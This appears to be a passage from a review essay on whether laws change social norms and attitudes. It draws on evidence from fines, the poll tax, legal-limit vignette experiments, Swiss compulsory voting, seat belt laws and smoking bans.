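Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations for this result and concluded that their data could not rule out either, though many readers take the result as proof that the fine destroyed a sense of obligation. In the first explanation, parents had seen the waiting teacher as generous and felt they shouldn't exploit that generosity, but the fine turned the wait into a service for sale. The service was a bargain, since a babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The second explanation doesn't involve morals. The contract didn't mention lateness, so parents may have feared something worse than a fine, such as losing their child's place. They learned from the fine that nothing worse would happen, and they still knew this after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini did not ask parents what they thought of being late.

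Another possibility, based on Bénabou and Tirole's reasoning about harm, is that parents concluded from the 10-shekel fine that lateness did little harm. At the time, the fine in Israel was 75 shekels for parking illegally and 360 for failing to clean up after a dog.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment in ten centers, this time recording each family's lateness. Lateness again increased after the fine began, and it increased further after the fine ended. The families who had been late most often at the start showed the largest increase. This is evidence against the idea that the fine mainly made conscientious parents less punctual, though the researchers published only a short summary. In surveys, by contrast, people who read about a day-care center with a similar fine said it would make them late less often, and they returned to their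 original answers once the fine was removed. Survey answers are weaker evidence than parents' actual behavior, but so far the same two researchers have run both field experiments, and even they thought a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

### Damage that outlasts the law

The British poll tax provides evidence on a larger scale, though here people objected to the law itself. In 1990, Margaret Thatcher's government replaced a local property tax in England and Wales with a flat charge on every adult, rich or poor. Many people thought it unfair and refused to pay, and in 1993 the government returned to taxing property. *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion* (Besley, Jensen and Persson, 2023) uses the episode to study what happens to a norm after a shock.

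They adapted Bénabou and Tirole's model so that taxpayers know only how many people evaded the tax in the past. In the worked example above, suppose an unfair rule makes complying feel 0.10 more costly to everyone for one year. The cutoff rises from 0.50 to 0.60, and compliance drops from 75% to 64%. The rule is gone the next year, but people remember that many others disobeyed, so disobeying carries less stigma. Compliance recovers to 72% that year, 74% the next, and 75% the year after. If people didn't care about their reputations, it would have recovered at once.

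Real recovery took much longer. Besley and colleagues collected 30 years of data from 346 local councils, measuring evasion as the share of tax due that a council failed to collect. It averaged 2.8% in the 1980s, rose to between 10% and 15% under the poll tax, and was still 6.3% in the first two years after the government abolished it. They then split the councils into two groups, with higher and lower evasion during the poll tax, after adjusting for income, housing, party politics and other differences. The two groups had looked alike in the 1980s, but after the poll tax ended, the higher-evasion councils lost more revenue than the others every year until 2002. The episode cost about £5 billion in 2009 prices, half of it after the poll tax ended.

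Besley and colleagues checked whether some councils were just poor at collecting taxes. Evasion was about four percentage points higher where the Labour Party, which opposed the poll tax, controlled the council, but the lasting gap remained after they accounted for this. The same councils also collected business taxes, and evasion of those showed no similar pattern, so weak administration is an unlikely cause. But residents may have learned from experience that they could get away with not paying, much like the parents in Haifa. The data record payments, not opinions, so they show a lasting change in behavior, and a weaker norm is a plausible explanation.

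### When nobody reports the offender

Bénabou and Tirole assume that the government sees who complies, but in practice officials usually depend on other people to tell them. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners found in 2014 that 42% of the frauds it studied came to light through tips and only 2% through the police or other law enforcement. Acemoglu and Jackson (2017) built a model around this dependence on other people in *Social Norms and the Enforcement of Laws*.

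In their model, people choose how far to go in some harmful behavior, such as tax evasion, and then meet a partner at random. Both partners do better if their behavior matches, since it is hard to hide half of a sale from the tax office when the other party reports all of it. The law sets a limit on the behavior. Someone who obeys the limit gains by reporting a partner who doesn't, but someone who breaks it stays silent because an investigation would expose them both.

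The risk of breaking a law therefore depends on how many people obey it. Suppose officials detect 5% of offenders by themselves and the fine is 100. If 90% of people obey, an offender's chance of getting caught is 5% plus 90% of the remaining 95%, or 90.5%, and the expected fine is 90.50. If only 30% obey, the chance is 33.5% and the expected fine is 33.50, even though the law and the official fine are the same.

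A strict law can backfire when it suddenly bans something most people do. Most people become offenders and can no longer report anyone, so even more people break the law. Raising the fine makes some of them comply, but those who continue go further, because they now expect to deal only with the worst of the other offenders. If the law bans a little more at a time, most people keep complying, and each generation grows up with a stricter norm and can accept a stricter law. The damage can also spread to other laws. For example, people who commit a minor drug offense may be unwilling to call the police about a burglary.

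Acemoglu and Jackson offer historical examples but no statistical test. One example, the change in norms in the American South after federal civil rights laws, doesn't obviously support gradual reform, since those laws conflicted sharply with local custom and federal enforcement played a large part. The mechanism is also weaker for conduct that no one outside the group sees, such as smuggling, because smugglers, as they note, mostly deal with other smugglers.

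### Beliefs about values, and values themselves

Acemoglu and Jackson define a norm descriptively, as the behavior that people expect from others. Bénabou and Tirole model how a law can also change what people believe about others' values and about the harm an act does. But they take the distribution of v as given, so no law in their model makes anyone care more or less about doing right. They consider this a good approximation for a whole country, whose population is fixed. The assumption is less convincing over a generation, and it rules out the kind of change that Cooter called internalization.

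*An empirically based dynamic approach to sustainable climate policy design* (Schmelz and Bowles, 2026) reports a survey of a representative sample of 3,306 Germans about measures to promote a carbon-neutral way of life. Enforced restrictions provoked strong opposition because they limit freedom, even among people who would adopt the same habits voluntarily. Schmelz and Bowles warn that enforcement could crowd out the green values people already hold. But someone can dislike an order to eat less meat and still care about the climate. The survey recorded reactions to the prospect of enforcement, so it is better evidence of resentment than of a lasting change in values.

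## Do people judge an act differently because it is illegal?

Models of honor and stigma assume that people think worse of someone who breaks a law. Researchers began testing this in the 1960s. After England and Wales decriminalized attempted suicide in 1961, Nigel Walker and Michael Argyle surveyed people and reported in 1964 that those who knew of the change condemned the act about as much as those who thought it was still a crime. In 1967 Leonard Berkowitz and Walker had students rate the morality of various acts, told some of them what the law was and others what their fellow students thought, and asked for new ratings. Learning the law shifted their judgments, but learning their peers' opinion generally shifted them more.

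Both tests leave room for other explanations. People who had followed the news about the suicide law may have differed from the rest even before the law changed. Students who hear that an act is illegal may conclude that it does harm, or that the researchers want them to disapprove. To isolate the law's effect, a researcher needs to compare two equally harmful acts that differ only in whether they are legal.

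### Two sides of a legal limit

Laws that set an exact limit let researchers compare two nearly identical acts, one legal and one illegal. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2023), in *Law and Norms*, used such laws in experiments with about 7,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and China. In Britain they used a blood alcohol limit of 0.08% for drivers. Driving at 0.079% is legal and driving at 0.081% is not, though the two are about equally dangerous. If people judge the second much more harshly, the law is the likely reason.

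This comparison also deals with reverse causation. Public worry about teenage drinking may well have led Parliament to restrict alcohol sales. But people without an age limit in mind would see little moral difference between selling to someone two months before a birthday and selling to the same person two months later.

The detailed figures below come from the working-paper version by Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021), which covers about 5,800 people in the UK and China. Participants read five short stories:

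- A man has sex with a younger person he met at a party, after checking her ID card.
- A shopkeeper sells alcohol to a young customer with a reputation as a vandal.
- A man returns from abroad with cash that he doesn't declare at customs.
- A woman drives home after drinking on a night out.
- A woman drives on a motorway at about the speed limit.

The characters in the stories know the limit and which side of it they are on. Each participant saw only one version of each story, so nobody could compare the 0.079% driver with the 0.081% one. Participants also read ten other stories, included to hide the purpose of the study. One, about a person driving slowly and safely without a seat belt, helped participants separate what is legal from what is appropriate.

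Participants rated each act on four levels, from "very socially appropriate" to "very socially inappropriate", which the researchers scored as +1, +0.33, −0.33 and −1. To measure perceived norms, the researchers paid people for accuracy. In one version, participants tried to choose the rating that most others would choose. The researchers drew a fifth of them for payment, picked one story at random and paid £30 if the rating matched the most common one.

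This method has a weakness, because participants could also match each other by calling everything legal appropriate and everything illegal inappropriate. So in a second version, one group gave its own opinions without a bonus, and the researchers paid a separate group to guess the first group's most common answer. The first group had no reason to use legality to coordinate, so the guessers had little reason to either.

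The table shows how far the average rating fell from the version just inside the law to the version just outside it. The ranges cover four British groups: 197 students and 375 members of the public who tried to match each other, 334 who guessed the opinions of others, and 342 who gave their own.

| Story | Just legal | Just illegal | Fall in average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of consent | 16 years 1 month | 15 years 11 months | 0.74 to 0.96 |
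| Alcohol sale | 18 years 1 month | 17 years 11 months | 0.86 to 1.10 |
| Undeclared cash | €9,900 | €10,100 | 0.86 to 0.97 |
| Drink driving | 0.079% | 0.081% | 0.38 to 0.61 |
| Speeding | 69 mph | 71 mph | 0.27 to 0.78 |

Neighboring answers on the scale are 0.67 apart, so a fall of 0.9 takes an average rating of "somewhat appropriate" past "somewhat inappropriate". In the first three stories, an extra month or €100 made almost no difference to ratings of acts on the same side of the limit. In the driving stories, ratings also fell gradually as the driver drank more or drove faster, and the figures in the table include some of that gradual decline. After allowing for it, the general public's ratings fell by 0.46 to 0.59 at the two driving limits and by 0.80 to 1.14 at the other three. Among students, the speed limit had no statistically reliable effect.

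The study's closest test of personal attitudes comes from the people who gave their own opinions. Their ratings fell about as much as the guesses about others' opinions did. For undeclared cash, people's own ratings fell by 0.86 and the guesses fell by 0.97. The legal limit therefore affected what people thought of the act as well as what they believed others thought.

### Why the limit matters

Lane and colleagues explain the fall with a version of Bénabou and Tirole's model of honor and stigma. Someone who sells alcohol to a customer of 17 years and 11 months makes the same profit as someone who sells to an 18-year-old, but also risks a penalty and a criminal record. Onlookers conclude that a person who takes that risk cares less about the harm.

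To test this, the researchers asked another 2,767 British people to judge the character of the person in a story by rating how likely that person was to keep a promise to a friend, return extra change to a cashier or volunteer for a charity. At the legal limits for consent, alcohol and cash, ratings of honesty fell by 0.54 to 0.68 and ratings of trustworthiness by 0.44 to 0.61. Ratings of altruism fell less. Among participants asked to guess the common opinion, 65% thought the traveler was likely to return the extra change when he carried €9,900, compared with 17% when he carried €10,100. This is direct evidence that a law can change an act's social meaning, which Lessig had argued mainly from historical examples.

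Participants might also react to any number that someone presents as a limit. To test this, the researchers added a placebo limit to each story and tried it on 1,554 people. In the speeding story, the driver remembered a petition arguing that speeds up to 75 mph were appropriate and faster ones were not. In the drink-driving story, a panel of scientists favored a limit of 0.075%. Seven of the ten tests (five stories, each with two payment methods) showed no reliable change at the placebo limit. The cash rating fell by 0.22 at the placebo limit, but by 0.88 at the real one. In one speeding test, ratings rose slightly for speeds beyond 75 mph, the opposite of what the petition would suggest.

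The exception was drink driving. Under one payment method, the scientists' limit lowered ratings as much as the legal limit did. Participants may have taken the scientists' limit as information about danger. If so, the legal limit might influence them in the same way, and trusted experts could have as much influence without a law.

### Intent, detection and doubt

The size of the penalty doesn't explain why the driving limits mattered less. In the UK, failing to declare cash can lead to a fine of up to £5,000, while drink driving can lead to six months in prison. Lane and colleagues asked 1,051 participants whether police could measure each offense accurately, whether they would act on it, and whether the person could have avoided breaking the law. These participants thought police were less able to measure speeding than the three non-driving offenses, and that drivers were more likely to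 speed by accident.

Ratings fell further among people who were sure the offense was deliberate, in every story except age of consent. They also fell further among people who were sure police could measure it, in every story except drink driving. Expected police leniency made a clear difference only in the cash story. These results fit the character explanation, because an accidental or doubtful offense reveals little about a person. But the researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, and people who strongly disapprove of an act may be quicker to call it deliberate.

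The pattern also counts against the simpler explanation that people disapprove of all lawbreaking equally, because ratings would then fall by about the same amount at every limit. Respect for the law could still explain part of the fall, since a driver who drifts to 71 mph hardly seems to be defying it.

The same experiment with 248 students in China produced large falls for undeclared cash and speeding, smaller ones for alcohol and age of consent, and no reliable fall for drink driving. So the effect doesn't depend on a strong rule of law, for which one index ranked China 80th of 113 countries and the UK 10th. But the most influential laws differ between countries, and a student sample is weak evidence about China as a whole.

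*Normative Ambiguity, Social Norms, and the Expressive Power of Law* (Leibovitch and Teichman 2025) reports a similar test with 2,913 people. The law changed perceived norms most when the situation was ambiguous, and less when participants had other information that helped them judge it. This supports Nadler's reply to Schauer that law can guide people who have no settled view.

### Does it matter who breaks the law?

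Police and courts treat groups differently, so a conviction might reveal more about one person's character than another's. Goerges, Lane and colleagues (2023) tested whether people judge lawbreaking by some groups more harshly in *Equal before the (expressive power of) law?*. They varied the gender of a person in each story for about 2,000 participants in Texas, and whether the person was Black or white for about 2,000 in Florida. In most stories this was the person who might be breaking the law, and in a few it was someone the act affected.

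Ratings again fell at the legal limits, including some that apply to employers. In the Texas experiment, they fell by 0.67 when a manager paid a female worker just under the minimum wage, and by 0.93 when a manager offered a female employee slightly less parental leave than the law requires. The drops were almost identical for men.

In 11 of 12 tests, race and gender made no reliable difference to how far ratings fell at the legal limit. The exception was a father giving his son a gun when the son was just under the legal age, where ratings fell by 0.37 if the father was Black and by 0.08 if he was white. With six tests in the Florida experiment, one such gap could easily arise by chance, and after correction for the number of tests it was no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.057).

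Goerges and colleagues had enough participants to detect moderate differences, but could have missed small ones. Biases in policing may also have opposite effects that cancel out. If innocent members of a group are often convicted, a conviction is weaker evidence about their character. If police also catch more of the group's real offenders, breaking the law is riskier for them, so doing it is stronger evidence about their character. A simpler possibility is that people judged only the conduct. But the researchers paid participants to match the most common answer, which may have discouraged them from expressing a prejudice they didn't expect others to admit.

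### What a rating doesn't show about values

These experiments show that a law can change how people judge a particular act, but not that it changes their values. Someone who thinks drinking at 17 is harmless may still condemn selling beer to a customer a month short of 18, only because it is illegal. If Parliament lowered the legal age to 17, this person might accept the same sale the next day. Someone whose values had changed would still object, and would probably also care more about other risks to teenagers.

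The method also can't detect a general change of opinion. Suppose decades of age limits have made the British more worried about teenage drinking at every age. Ratings would be lower on both sides of the limit, but the difference between them could stay the same. Lane and colleagues make a similar point about speeding. If the limit dropped from 70 to 65 mph, drivers might stop accepting 74 mph, but a test at the limit wouldn't detect this.

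Bilz and Nadler proposed looking for a wider change by studying conduct that the law does not regulate. Germany's Supply Chain Act requires companies to guard against human rights abuses and environmental damage among their suppliers, but requires nothing of shoppers. *The expressive function of legal norms* therefore measured how much a representative sample of people would pay, in real money, for socks certified by the Fair Wear Foundation. Shoppers who paid more because of the law would be doing more than obeying it. But paying more is still behavior, and a shopper might do it because other people now seem to expect it.

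### When the law itself changes

Legal limits that have stood for years can't show what happens when a law is new. Court rulings offer one way to find out, because American federal appeals courts generally assign judges to cases at random, and a judge's politics and background help predict the ruling. Daniel Chen and Susan Yeh used this to study free speech cases about sexually explicit material, and found that more permissive rulings made attitudes to sex more liberal in the regions where they applied. Random assignment makes reverse causation unlikely, but a permissive ruling also makes explicit material easier to sell, so people may have responded to the material rather than the ruling.

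An experiment that Chen and Yeh published in 2014 avoids this problem. They hired data-entry workers to type up newspaper summaries of court decisions on obscenity and randomly assigned each worker liberal or conservative decisions. Liberal decisions made workers' own standards more liberal and led them to see their community's standards as more liberal. Religious workers also saw their community as more liberal, but their own standards became more conservative. A law can therefore shift people's perception of a norm in one direction and their own attitudes in the other.

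Roberto Galbiati and colleagues (2021) studied perceived norms using daily surveys from the period when the UK introduced its first COVID-19 lockdown, in March 2020. They found that this sudden change of law changed what people thought society expected of them, and that supporters of different parties came to agree more about those expectations. Lane and colleagues warn that studies of this kind can't fully separate the effect of a new law from the effects of the events around it. That is a serious problem here, because the death toll and the news coverage were growing daily.

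Evidence on behavior comes from Switzerland. *Is there an expressive function of Law?* (Funk 2004, the draft of an article published in 2007) studied cantons, or states, where voting was a legal duty. In five of them, people who didn't vote paid a fine, usually one franc (less than a dollar). Four of the five abolished the duty at different times, and Funk compared their turnout with turnout in other cantons in national elections from 1951 to 1999. Abolishing the duty lowered turnout by 6 to 10 percentage points on average.

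Saving a franc is unlikely to explain that. Postal voting saved voters a trip to the polls, a much larger saving, yet turnout didn't rise reliably when cantons introduced it. The fine therefore probably mattered little as a cost.

The effect varied widely between cantons. In Aargau, where about 80% of people had voted, turnout fell by 16 to 18 points after the canton abolished the duty to vote. This fits Bénabou and Tirole's prediction that social pressure amplifies a law's effect most where nearly everyone complies. In Zurich, turnout didn't fall reliably. In St. Gallen, it had already dropped sharply before abolition, which suggests that the drop led to abolition rather than the reverse. When Funk allowed each canton its own long-term trend, only Aargau still showed a large, clear effect.

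Zurich had also raised its fine from 1 franc to 10 while the duty was in force, and Funk suspects that residents came to see the fine as a price for staying at home, as the parents in Haifa may have done. This is a guess, since Funk had only four changes of law to study. Funk also measured only turnout, so we can't tell whether Aargau's residents lost a sense of duty, stopped worrying about their neighbors' opinion, or just no longer received the yearly bill that reminded them to vote.

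Laboratory games can separate some of these explanations. In Tyran and Feld's 2006 game, a mild penalty worked only when players had voted for it. Voting might matter because taking part commits people to a rule, or because they learn from the result what others want. *The Democracy Premium in Expressive Law* (Hermstrüwer and Khesali, 2025) tested these two possibilities with a game in which players could steal from each other. Some groups voted on a rule and learned the result, some voted without learning it, and some didn't vote. Players who learned the result stole significantly less than players in either of the other conditions.

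Learning the result therefore seems to matter more than taking part. That supports McAdams's idea that people treat a law as evidence of what others approve of. But the game measured stealing, so it can't show whether the players came to think stealing was worse.

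## Did seat belt laws and smoking bans change attitudes as well as habits?

Seat belt laws and smoking bans are the strongest support for the idea that people who are forced to change their behavior will later come to agree with the change. These laws changed what millions of people did in cars and pubs every week, and researchers surveyed some of those people before and after. In experiments, by contrast, researchers record only how people react to a few sentences about a law.

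After a law passes, people may come to support it, believe that the behavior it bans does harm, or think worse of those who still do it. These opinions can change separately. For example, a smoker can welcome a smoke-free pub because the air is better, doubt that smoke hurts the bar staff, and think no worse of a friend who smokes outside.

### Belts before and after the law

Between 1990 and 2000, Spain, Poland and Portugal passed new laws on wearing seat belts in front seats. In both years, Steptoe, Wardle and colleagues surveyed about 10,000 university students in 13 European countries for *Seatbelt use, attitudes, and changes in legislation* (2002). UCL's *Stronger 'buckle up' laws change attitudes among young drivers* (2002) reports that the share who said they wore belts rose from 56% to 80% in Spain, from 25% to 76% in Poland and from 30% to 94% in Portugal. Portuguese students went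 from being among the least likely to wear belts to being the most likely.

Greece, Hungary and Ireland tightened enforcement with more checks and higher fines, and seat belt use rose by 7% to 32%. In countries where neither the law nor its enforcement changed, use stayed about the same, with one exception. The students reported their own seat belt use, but their answers correlated closely with national surveys (0.91).

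The students also rated how important it is to wear a belt, and these ratings rose more in countries where belt use rose more. Steptoe thought it probable that the law established the habit and that students then found its benefits outweighed the nuisance, but accepted that the data could not show whether the habit or the attitude came first. Different students were surveyed in 1990 and 2000, so nobody could check whether the people who started wearing belts were the ones who changed their minds. A student can also think belts are important without supporting the law or condemning a friend who doesn't wear one.

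Sweden made seat belts compulsory in 1975, and car owners there had more favorable opinions of belts on average in 1976 than in 1971. In 1972 the Swedish National Road and Transport Research Institute had found, in *The Use of Safety Belts*, that about 30% of the drivers and passengers it observed wore them. Researchers gave a questionnaire about discomfort, inconvenience, worry, risk and how well belts work to 368 car owners in 1971 and to another 526 from the same population in 1976. The change in opinion was large for discomfort and inconvenience. Owners who had started to wear belts when the law came in were more favorable, but those who still never wore them were more negative than nonusers had been in 1971.

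That last result looks like a backlash, in which a law turns people against what it requires, but it could also appear if nobody had changed their mind. Suppose 100 car owners rate belts from 0 to 10. Before the law, 30 wear belts and rate them 8. Of the other 70, 50 are fairly indifferent and rate belts 4.8, while 20 hate them and rate them 2, so the nonusers' average is 4. The law then gets the 50 indifferent owners to buckle up. The nonusers' average drops to 2 because only the 20 who hate belts are left, while the average of all 100 stays at 5.2. In Sweden the average for all owners did improve, so opinions must have changed too, but this kind of sorting may explain why the remaining nonusers looked more hostile.

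Belts had also improved. In 1969 Volvo introduced the inertia reel, which lets a belt move with its wearer and locks it in a crash. Bohlin (1977), in *Fifteen years with the three point safety belt*, called the reel the great breakthrough in making belts handy, and reported that before the law, belt use was much higher in cars with these improvements than in the average Swedish car. As more Swedes bought cars with reels, some of the drop in complaints about discomfort would have happened even without a law.

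Health information is a weaker alternative explanation for changed attitudes toward seat belts than toward smoking. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein pointed out that by the 1970s research had shown that most people knew belts prevent injuries, yet few wore them. Almost every trip ends safely, which reinforces the habit of not wearing a belt. Drivers who buckle up to avoid a fine soon learn whether a belt is uncomfortable, but they can't learn from an ordinary trip that it saves lives. This may be why the Swedish owners' opinions about comfort and convenience changed so much.

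In the United States, where each state has its own belt law, Maggie Wittlin found in 2011 that differences in penalties could not fully explain why belt use varied between states, and that a law in one state also had effects in neighboring states. Lane and colleagues, who describe the study, note that Wittlin did not measure norms. The effects in neighboring states could occur even if nobody disapproved of driving without a belt, because drivers who often cross a state line may just keep the habit, and people who hear about a neighboring state's law may expect their own state to follow.

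### Ireland's smoke-free pubs

Surveys on smoking bans address the question more directly, because researchers asked smokers whether they wanted the bans. On March 29, 2004, Ireland became the first country to ban smoking in all indoor workplaces, including restaurants and pubs, with few exemptions. In *Reductions in tobacco smoke pollution and increases in support for smoke-free public places*, Fong, Hyland and colleagues (2006) interviewed 769 Irish smokers by telephone about three months before the ban and again eight to nine months after it. They asked the same questions of 416 smokers in the United Kingdom, which had no such law yet. The table shows the results as percentages of smokers.

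| | Ireland, before | Ireland, after | UK, before | UK, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saw smoking on last visit to a pub | 98 | 5 | 98 | 97 |
| Saw smoking on last visit to a restaurant | 85 | 3 | 78 | 62 |
| Saw smoking at work in the past month | 62 | 14 | 37 | 34 |
| Allowed smoking in their home | 85 | 80 | 82 | 76 |
| Smoked in the car with nonsmokers | 42 | 45 | 38 | 30 |

Support for Ireland's indoor smoking ban rose almost as quickly as indoor smoking disappeared. The share of Irish smokers who thought smoking should be banned everywhere indoors rose from 13% to 46% for pubs, from 45% to 77% for restaurants, and from 43% to 67% for workplaces. Support grew more in Ireland than in the UK for every kind of place the researchers compared.

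The level of support depended on the question. When asked directly, 64% of Irish smokers supported the total ban in pubs, but 83% called the bans in pubs and other places a good or very good thing. Evidently some were glad of the law overall but would still have liked to be able to smoke in part of the pub. In the UK, where the question was about a hypothetical ban in pubs, 25% of smokers supported it.

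Fong and colleagues linked the change to the finding in social psychology that attitudes often adjust to fit new behavior. The usual explanation for that finding is cognitive dissonance, but its effect is weak when people are forced to change their behavior, as Irish smokers were. It seems more likely that smokers learned what an evening in a smoke-free pub was like, which they could only imagine before the ban. Research on life satisfaction also fits this explanation. Smokers who didn't quit were less satisfied just before a ban began and more satisfied once it was in force.

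### Five years of the French ban

Attitudes may not settle within eight months of a ban, so it helps to survey people again years later. France banned smoking in workplaces, stations and schools in February 2007 and in bars and restaurants in January 2008. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of France's Indoor Smoke-Free Law* (Fong, Craig and colleagues, 2013) reports interviews with about 1,700 smokers and 500 nonsmokers shortly before the first ban, late in 2008 and late in 2012. Interviewers questioned many of the same people each time and recruited new ones to replace those who dropped out.

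| Percentage who | Smokers, before | Smokers, 2008 | Smokers, 2012 | Nonsmokers, before | Nonsmokers, 2008 | Nonsmokers, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support the ban in bars | 29 | 61 | 77 | 62 | 82 | 88 |
| Support the ban in restaurants | 53 | 77 | 88 | 80 | 90 | 94 |
| Want no smoking in indoor workplaces | 42 | 54 | 69 | 53 | 62 | 73 |
| Want no smoking in outdoor eating areas | not asked | 37 | 35 | not asked | 32 | 35 |
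| Never allow smoking in their home | 23 | 27 | 37 | 44 | 52 | 61 |

Before the ban, smokers were 33 points less likely than nonsmokers to support smoke-free bars. By 2012 the gap was 10 points. Smokers' support grew by another 16 points after 2008, when the ban in bars was no longer new. This continued growth suggests that smokers were getting used to the ban, or that opinion was already moving in that direction. If they had only taken the law as a sign of public approval, most of the change should have come when it passed.

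The researchers had no comparison country without a ban, so they couldn't separate those two explanations directly. But support for a ban in outdoor eating areas provides a rough test. It stayed level between 2008 and 2012 among both smokers and nonsmokers, while support for the indoor bans grew. If the French had been turning against smoking in general, support for smoke-free terraces should have grown too. People seem to have come to accept the indoor bans without wanting them extended. One weakness of the test is that smokers had started using the terraces when bars sent them outside, which gave them a new reason to oppose a ban there.

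In France in 2008, 89% of smokers and 90% of nonsmokers already wanted a ban on smoking in cars with children. The country had no such ban, so nearly everyone disapproved of the practice before it was illegal, and a law could have raised support only slightly.

### Smoking at home, where no ban applied

The bans didn't cover private homes, so a decline in smoking there would meet one of the tests that Bilz and Nadler proposed for a change in moral belief. Opponents had predicted that smokers would smoke more at home once they couldn't smoke in the pub.

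That prediction failed in both Ireland and France. In Ireland the share of smokers who allowed smoking at home fell from 85% to 80%. It also fell from 82% to 76% in the UK, where people still smoked in pubs, so the ban had no visible effect on smoking rules in Irish homes in its first year. The data on cars don't support a spillover either. The share of smokers who smoked in the car with nonsmokers fell by 8 points in the UK and did not change reliably in Ireland.

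Smoke-free homes increased more in France, but slowly. Among French smokers, the increase in the first year was too small to be reliable, but the share with a smoke-free home then rose from 27% to 37% over the next four years. A ban might need that long to affect private habits. Without a comparison country, though, the trend seen in British homes explains the rise equally well, and smoke-free homes also became more common among French nonsmokers.

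A study by Mons and colleagues, which Fong and colleagues cite, followed individual smokers in several European countries and found that those who favored smoke-free bars were more likely to make their homes smoke-free later. This supports a connection between the attitude and the habit, but it doesn't show that the ban created the attitude. Smokers who were already uneasy about how their smoke affected other people would be likely both to favor smoke-free bars and to make their homes smoke-free.

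### Beliefs about harm and opinions of smokers

The Irish and French surveys mostly measured acceptance of the rule. Pacheco (2013), in *Attitudinal Policy Feedback and Public Opinion*, also examined beliefs about secondhand smoke and feelings toward smokers. American states banned smoking in restaurants at different times, so Pacheco could compare opinions before and after the bans. After a ban, people thought secondhand smoke was more harmful and felt more antipathy toward smokers. People who had lived with a ban for a long time were also more likely to support further restrictions in public places.

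The first result fits the idea that people take a law as evidence of danger, although they might also learn about the danger from the campaigns and news reports that accompany a ban. The second is the closest any of these studies comes to showing moral disapproval. But antipathy is broader than disapproval, since a diner may dislike smokers because of the smell or because they block the restaurant door, without thinking that smoking is wrong.

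Pacheco's third result seems to conflict with the French evidence, since French support for smoke-free terraces didn't grow over four years. Both findings could hold if people most readily support extending a ban to places like those it already covers. Someone used to smoke-free restaurants can easily imagine a smoke-free bar, but may see less need for a ban on a terrace, which already has fresh air.

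Public opinion also influenced laws. In research that the University of Michigan publicized in *Public opinion lights the fire for politicians to adopt anti-smoking bans* (2012), Pacheco found that people who lived closer to a state with a smoking ban were more likely to support one. Politicians in their own states eventually responded with bans. So a ban in one state can shift opinion in nearby states, as Wittlin's seat belt result might suggest, and that opinion can then lead to bans there.

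This makes the effect of any one ban hard to measure. Comparing a state with its neighbors normally corrects for shared trends, but if the ban has influenced the neighbors too, the comparison underestimates its effect.

The longest recent record of American attitudes toward smoking restrictions comes from a study led by David Strong of UC San Diego, published in June 2026. According to the university, the researchers used answers from 1.5 million people in all 50 states between 1992 and 2022. Respondents said whether smoking should be allowed in places such as hospitals, workplaces, restaurants, bars, playgrounds and casinos, and the researchers combined the answers into a scale of support for restricting smoking. Support grew steadily over the 30 years, and smoking was less common in states with stronger support.

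Steady national growth doesn't show whether the bans had an effect. If opinion jumped in each state in the year of its ban, and the bans were spread over many years, the national average would still climb smoothly. The scale measures where people want smoking restricted, not whether they think worse of smokers.

*Trends in Social Norms Toward Cigarette Smoking and E-cigarette Use* (Vu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tracked perceived norms among Americans aged 12 to 17 from 2015 to 2021. It measured whether respondents' friends smoked, whether people important to them viewed smoking negatively, and whether they thought the public disapproved. According to the research bulletin Connections, cigarettes became less and less acceptable, while norms about e-cigarettes varied more. If young people had come to object to inhaling nicotine in general, the two should have moved together, though young people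 may think e-cigarettes are less harmful. The figures also don't show what the law contributed to either trend.

### Health information, earlier decline and quitting

American attitudes to smoking had been under pressure for decades before most bans. In 1964 the Surgeon General, the government's chief public health official, published the report that established the health risks of smoking. Congress required warnings on cigarette packets the following year and limited tobacco advertising in 1969 (Bilz and Nadler). The share of American adults who smoke fell from about 42% in the mid-1960s to 9% in 2025. Fortune (2026) attributes the decline to taxes, higher prices, public education and changes in social acceptability as well as to bans. Pacheco (2011), in *Public Opinion on Smoking and Anti-Smoking Policies*, found that opinion changed while smoking declined, laws multiplied and health reports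 appeared, so the change in opinion has several possible causes.

Health information could explain a slow change in opinion more easily than a sudden one. Irish and British smokers had access to the same medical evidence in 2004, but only the Irish had just lived through a national ban, and Irish support grew much faster. Publicity about a ban is harder to rule out as a cause. In France, media campaigns warned about secondhand smoke before each phase of the smoking ban. Before California's smoke-free bar law of the late 1990s, health officials broadcast the testimony of bar workers and sent staff to talk to bar owners, so attitudes there changed partly through efforts to make the law possible.

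Part of the change could be due to a decline that began before the law. In British restaurants, the share of smokers who saw smoking on their last visit fell from 78% to 62% in a year without a law. *Effect of Smoke-Free Legislation on Adult Smoking Behaviour in England* reports that about half of employees in England already had smoke-free workplaces before the 2007 ban, because employers had acted voluntarily. By 2009, 79% of the public supported the law, but much of that support probably predated it. British pubs were an exception to this gradual change. Nearly all of them were still smoky in early 2005, while Irish pubs had changed as soon as the law took effect. An earlier trend therefore explains the jump in support for smoke-free pubs less well than it explains the rest of the Irish evidence.

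Quitting could also raise support for smoking bans, because people who give up smoking may adopt nonsmokers' views. In 2004 Gallup found that 58% of Americans wanted their state to ban smoking in all workplaces, restaurants and bars, including 66% of nonsmokers and 32% of smokers. These figures imply that about 24% of the sample smoked. If only 9% had smoked and support within each group had stayed the same, overall support would have been 63%, only 5 points higher.

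The French data also limit how much of the rise in support can be explained by smokers quitting. The researchers kept counting people who quit as smokers, and by 2012 quitters made up about 17% of that group. Even if all of them had switched from opposing the ban in bars to supporting it, they would account for about 17 points of the 48-point rise. Smoking had also recently become more common in France, so a national decline in smoking can't explain the increase in support.

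Some smokers may also have hidden their opposition once the bans were popular, since the surveys measured support with direct questions rather than a list experiment.

### What made these laws easier to accept

People can see whether others are smoking and can usually see whether they are wearing a seat belt, so it is easy to learn what others do. The Swedish road institute found that front-seat passengers wore belts 10 to 15 times as often when the driver wore one. Some of this is because couples and friends have similar habits, but passengers can also follow the driver's example.

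Visibility also makes a rule easy to enforce. A bartender can see a lit cigarette and ask the customer to put it out, so a smoking ban doesn't depend on the police. Eight to nine months after the Irish ban, 94% of smokers said their local pubs fully enforced it, and inspectors in England found 98% to 99% compliance. Portugal's students are unlikely to have got used to seat belts if most of them had ignored the law.

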